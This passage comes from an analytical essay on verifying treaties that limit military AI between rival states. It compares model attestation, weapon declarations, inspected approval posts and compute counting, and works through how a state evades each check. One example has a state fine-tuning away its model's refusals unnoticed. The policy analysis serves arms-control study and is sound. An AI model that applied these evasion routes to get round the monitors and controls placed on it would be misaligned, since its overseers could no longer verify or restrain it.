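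The statement can be useful even without inspectors, because neither leader gains much by letting software start a nuclear war, so each has reason to keep the promise. A government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might think differently. In 1985 the Soviet Union began operating Perimeter, a partly automatic system for passing on launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership. According to most accounts, a few officers in a bunker would still make the final decision. The American public first learned of Perimeter in 1993, so for eight years a declared map of Soviet nuclear command could have left it out without the American public knowing.

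### Do inspectors have to cover everything?

Critics of pipeline verification can object that a pipeline has no clear boundary. Maven drew on 179 sources in one command alone, and CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000 users. The record that led to the Minab strike came from a database built in the 1980s. Inspectors who left that database out would miss the origin of the error, but including everything that fed Maven would mean inspecting much of American intelligence. Even the Pentagon may lack a full description of the pipeline. In April 2025 the US Government Accountability Office found that it had no framework to guide its wider effort to link sensors and commanders, of which Maven is a core part.

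The pipeline also keeps changing. Every software update can add a connection or remove a warning, so an inspection applies only to the version inspected. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that models that advise commanders may drift over time in ways their operators cannot detect.

Leaders can also order people to bypass a treaty's approval screen. If American commanders skipped their own database's warnings to save time, a government set on war would hardly let the screen stop it.

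The best reply is that inspectors need to cover only the steps that every strike must pass through. In the earlier graph of State A's pipeline, the two paths used different planners but shared the approval and release stages. Inspectors who watched those two stages could ignore the 179 sources, the planning model and most of the 80,000 users.

This answers the objection about edges fairly well. Ignoring everything upstream would be a serious loss for a treaty meant to protect civilians, because the mistake at Minab began upstream. It matters less for a treaty against surprise attack, since B mainly wants to know whether A is about to launch 300 missiles and cares less about the accuracy of A's target records.

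Putting approval and release in a small separate program, much like the checkpoint Mittelsteadt suggests for a weapon's firing controls, would also help with updates. A would rarely change that program, and B would check its fingerprint. A could then update the rest of its pipeline every week without asking anyone.

The reply is weakest against a deliberate bypass, because the hardware, and not just the rules, must force every strike through the inspected post. Long-range missiles could meet this condition if they cannot fire without a code from that post. A could still remove the locks, but this would take time on each missile, and B might notice the work. Artillery batteries do not meet the condition, since their crews need only a radio and a set of coordinates, and neither do thousands of small drones. With those weapons, each crew is a release point, and inspectors who watched only the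 official one would see only the strikes A chose to send through it.

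## Which combination of checks could rival states accept?

State B could check State A's planning model, its large drones or the approval post for its long-range missiles, but A has a way around each of these checks. A treaty could also combine them. Which checks the two states can agree on depends on how much cheating each would catch and how much it would reveal to an enemy.

### Four possible treaties

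Suppose A and B are considering four designs, each of which would bind both sides equally.

- Attested models: each side tests the other's planning model, then checks remotely that the tested file is the one in service.
- Declared weapons: each side declares its missiles and large drones by type, and the type rule decides which drones count as autonomous.
- Inspected approvals: long-range missiles cannot fire without a code from a post that the other side inspects, and each side sends the other an hourly count of approved strikes.
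- All three together.

The table scores them on the four tests that nuclear arms control suggests for a good unit. The scores are judgements.

| Design | Observable | Countable | Hard to replace unnoticed | Close to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested models | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Declared weapons | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Inspected approvals | Fair | Good | Fair | Good |
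| All three | Fair | Good | Fair | Good |

Model attestation is the weakest of these checks. State B can observe State A's model only if A cooperates and cannot break into the hardware that signs the model's fingerprint. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI while it is in use. Fifteen are already supported by commercial technology, but none was rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Counting models is not very informative, because A can run ten copies of one model. A can also move the work to staff officers or another planner. In addition, the model cannot independently determine who started a war.

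This design would catch A if A retrained its declared model and loaded the new version on the declared machine. If B asked for a fingerprint every hour, B would detect the change within an hour, while A would need until the second day to write 300 plans with the new model. B would get no warning if A's staff wrote the plans instead.

Declared weapons are easier to observe and count, since satellites can see large drones and launchers at their bases. Factory inspections would make secret additions harder. Scher and Thiergart, who propose such inspections to look for powerful new weapons, think states could set them up in two to four years if they overcame political reluctance and worries about secrecy. Replacement still scores only fair, because A could develop autonomous software in simulation without triggering the type rule. The number of weapons limits the size of an attack but does not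 show whether one is coming. B would probably notice a build-up over months, or 1,500 drones moving to the border over several days. It would miss small drones and have no warning of an attack by weapons already in range.

Inspected approvals are the check closest to an actual attack, because every strike with the covered missiles has to go through the post. Inspectors can count posts, locks and approvals, but they have to go inside to do it, and they cannot see whether the approving officer exercises any judgement. If A tried to remove the locks from 300 missiles, 20 crews working at two hours per missile would need 30 hours, and B might notice early. If A left the locks on and had ten officers at work, the hourly count would give B at most 90 minutes' warning. If A had approved the plans months earlier, B would get no warning before the codes went out. The design does not cover artillery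 or small drones.

The combination scores the same as inspected approvals alone. It needs at least as much access, and its best evidence about an attack still comes from the approval post. However, A may have to get past several checks at once, an advantage that a test of a single unit does not measure. Like the other designs, the combination does not cover systems that A never declares.

### Does A have to pass every check?

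Suppose that, in the months before an attack, the model check has a 30 percent chance of exposing state A's preparations, the weapon count 50 percent and the approval checks 40 percent. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the checks succeed or fail independently. If A has to get past all three, state B has a 79 percent chance of finding out (1 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6).

But A can choose its route. If staff officers write the plans, the model check no longer applies and B's chance of catching A falls to 70 percent. If A also attacks only with artillery and small drones, none of the three checks applies and the chance is zero. Baker and colleagues note more generally that a state trying to avoid detection will choose the part of a regime where it is least likely to be caught. Extra checks on a well-guarded route therefore add little while another route is unguarded.

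The unguarded route matters less if it can do less damage. Artillery cannot reach most of B's territory, so a treaty that covered only long-range missiles and large drones could still protect B's capital and its more distant bases. Small drones weaken this argument because they can be smuggled close to their targets. In June 2025 Ukraine took drones into Russia in lorries and hit bombers at bases as far away as Siberia.

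### Counting chips instead of silos

Computing power is the part of AI most like a missile launcher, because rival states could count it without inspecting any models. A large data centre takes months to build, stays in one place and uses a great deal of electricity, and only a few companies make the chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape detection by other states. Satellites can find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because their cooling equipment looks out of place on such small buildings. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. If the owner is hiding the site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice. The 10,000-chip figure rests on one analysis of public data, so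 intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Detection at this scale could work for the training of large general models, but it would not limit strike planning. If one chip needs an hour to write a plan, A would need nine chips to write its 200 plans a day, and one container of 100 chips could write 2,400 a day.

Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting computing power for military AI only. Limits on all advanced AI are contentious because they could hold back innovation, intrude on privacy and concentrate power. A military limit might avoid these problems. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that computing power tracks specific risks more closely in military AI than in AI generally. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that researchers still have to test this by measuring how computing power affects what AI can do in autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. If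 the link is strong, states could build a shared system to monitor military computing.

The hypothesis could hold for strategic planning, where larger general models may be much more capable, but it looks doubtful for narrower work, where Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough.

Deciding which computing counts as "military" is a bigger problem. The Pentagon relied on Claude models from Anthropic, a commercial developer, for classified work until 2026. If the treaty's limit excludes the computation used to train commercial models, it leaves out some of the most capable models that armed forces use. Including that computation would restrict general-purpose AI, which Fujimoto and Benz wanted to avoid.

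### Why the link between chips and capability loosens

Daley gives two reasons why training computation is "not a permanent proxy". More efficient methods let developers get the same capability from less computation, so a training run under a computation limit can still produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent. Models can also gain abilities without a new training run if they are given more computation when people use them.

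*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that took 10,000 chips would take about 280 chips two years later (10,000 ÷ 36), over the same training time. Satellites would probably find the site with 10,000 chips and miss the one with 280. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He warned that a legal threshold at that level could miss capable models, and Anthropic now recommends one ten times lower. A treaty could also lower its limit, but each reduction would extend it to smaller sites, which are harder to find.

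Ansari suggests that a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts may need only 10²⁴ operations of training for a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶. Chips are also getting better at running AI models. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. A treaty that counted computing power would not capture that gain, just as SALT I did not capture the extra warheads on each missile.

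B would also learn almost nothing about restraint from counting chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation of the original training. A could remove its model's refusals by fine-tuning it, without noticeably changing how much computing power it uses.

Another option is to measure the model itself. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies pace their work partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Loss may track capability more closely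 than a chip count does, but B cannot measure it by satellite.

Daley still defends monitoring training computation in the near term, but for a more modest purpose. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance so that neither was surprised, and both could keep developing AI. He calls such warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap". The warning has to come early, because monitors who discover a run after the developer has trained and copied the model can only report what has already happened. For A and B, such declarations could give notice of a powerful new general model, but not of an attack planned with models that A already had.

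### How more assurance can create more doubt

Suppose state A has 50 command posts, and rival state B suspects that one of them has a secret connection to the missiles. If inspectors visit *n* posts at random, their chance of visiting the connected one is *n*/50. B wants at least a 60 percent chance, which takes 30 visits. But A expects B to aim a missile at every post its inspectors have seen, so A will let them visit only ten. Ten visits give B a 20 percent chance, so no number of visits satisfies both states.

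*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) analyses this trade-off with a formal model. In the model, a deal needs monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating without giving the monitoring state a large military advantage, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why most Cold War agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor by itself. They also apply the model to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The obstruction left other states in doubt, which contributed to the war in 2003.

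Daley argues that with AI these problems make one another worse. A state that wants more assurance has to ask for more access, which would expose more of the other side's secrets. The other side therefore restricts access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the treaty can then cite this doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires still more access.

Better technology does not necessarily break this loop. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) observes that the information a state uses to monitor an agreement can also help it gain a military advantage. Daley adds that AI can both find violations in inspection data and infer secrets from it, even when a rival has stored the data for years. An inspected state would therefore have to worry about what secrets future software might find.

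He developed the argument for AI training, and it does not apply equally to the three units here.

The objection that counting weapons reveals secrets is weakest for large weapons, because satellites already show state B where state A's big drones and launchers are. A type rule, which counts every weapon of a given type regardless of its software, also lets A keep its control software private, but it overcounts the weapons that the limit is meant to cover.

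With models, exposure depends on the check. A fingerprint exposes very little, although changes to it would show how often A updates the model. Testing is more likely to start the loop. If B distrusts results from artificial scenarios, it will ask to test with A's real wartime inputs. A will refuse some of these requests, and B's critics can then say that the model passed only an unrealistic test.

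The argument is strongest for pipelines, because proof that A's approval step is real would also show B how to disrupt it in a war. Even the hourly count is risky. If A began approving defensive plans in a crisis because it feared an attack, B would see the count jump and might strike first. The two states would need to agree in advance on what a jump means and whom to call about it.

Daley's main remedy is monitoring that separates the evidence of compliance from the secrets and lets the inspected state check what the other side collected and kept. New START did something similar by letting crews cover the reentry vehicles before inspectors counted them. A and B could do the same by transmitting only the number of approvals, without names or targets. Daley expects such methods to slow the loop but not end it, and he considers them unproven for AI computing against a determined state.

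### What kinds of inspection have states accepted?

In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students spent two days analysing treaty data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. The data describe 99 provisions for checking compliance, from treaties signed between 1959 and 2015.

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, reports that the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 inspection provisions in treaties between two states. The parties' inspectors tended to get close access to particular items, while international organisations more often got access to whole areas. International organisations also carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, which typically follow a suspicion of cheating.

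A and B would therefore have more precedents for letting inspectors choose one missile and examine its lock than for letting a rival walk freely around a headquarters. They would also have a precedent for stationing inspectors permanently in one place. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors at a missile approval post could have a similarly narrow job, although a command post is more sensitive than a factory gate.

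Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, were in two-party treaties. Such clauses would suit a count of large drones, because without them A could hide its drones from B's satellites under a roof.

How much inspection states accept seems to depend on politics as well as danger. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, rates the intensity of verification in 31 agreements on a 100-point scale. START I got about 59, New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54, but the Biological Weapons Convention got only 19, though biological weapons are about as dangerous as nuclear ones. The researchers attribute the high scores to the symmetry between the two superpowers, which had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. For AI, they expect states to accept reporting requirements more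 readily than deep access to systems and training data.

These findings are suggestive at best. They come from a short exercise, and the published accounts disagree on whether the 99 provisions belong to 31 treaties or 33. Treaties with more provisions count for more in the percentages, and the researchers chose the weights behind the intensity scores. The data cover only agreements that states reached, so they cannot show which inspection demands made other negotiations fail.

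On this evidence, two rivals of similar strength could probably accept a narrow version of the combined design. They would count large weapons from above, inspect the locks on randomly chosen missiles and exchange fingerprints of their planning models. The hourly count of approvals would be harder to agree on, and they would probably not accept open access to each other's command posts.

### The danger of false assurance

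A treaty like this could leave B worse off if B's government took a passed check to mean more than it does. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A is preparing an attack. A's model will pass inspection if A is not preparing one, and will pass nine times in ten if A is, because A will usually plan the attack without the model. After a pass, B should put the chance of an attack at about 9 percent (0.09 ÷ 0.99). If B's government announced that A's military AI was "verified" and then moved its forces back from the border, it would be giving up real protection because of a check that lowered the estimated chance of an attack by only about one percentage point.

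Baker and colleagues raise the related concern that a state can comply fully with a technical rule without the rule achieving its purpose. Better inspection does not fix a badly chosen rule. It may even make relying on one more tempting, since a precise and reliable test result can look like stronger evidence about A's intentions than it is.

Supporters of partial checks can reply that a check can be useful without being decisive. If attestation keeps A from using its model, 300 plans will take 15 days instead of two, and more people will know about them. Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would reliably expose small AI projects, because they need so few people. A planning staff that works for two weeks is more likely to leak. If the chance of a leak were 5 percent a day in both cases, B's chance of hearing about the plans would be 10 percent over two days and 54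 percent over 15 (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

The reply is sound as long as A has no other fast planner and B keeps looking for leaks. B would lose much of the benefit if it cut its intelligence work because the model had passed. Inspectors could make that mistake less likely by reporting only what they had checked, for example that the declared model refused 3,000 requests and was running on the declared machine that morning. B's government would still have to judge A's intentions from everything else it knew.
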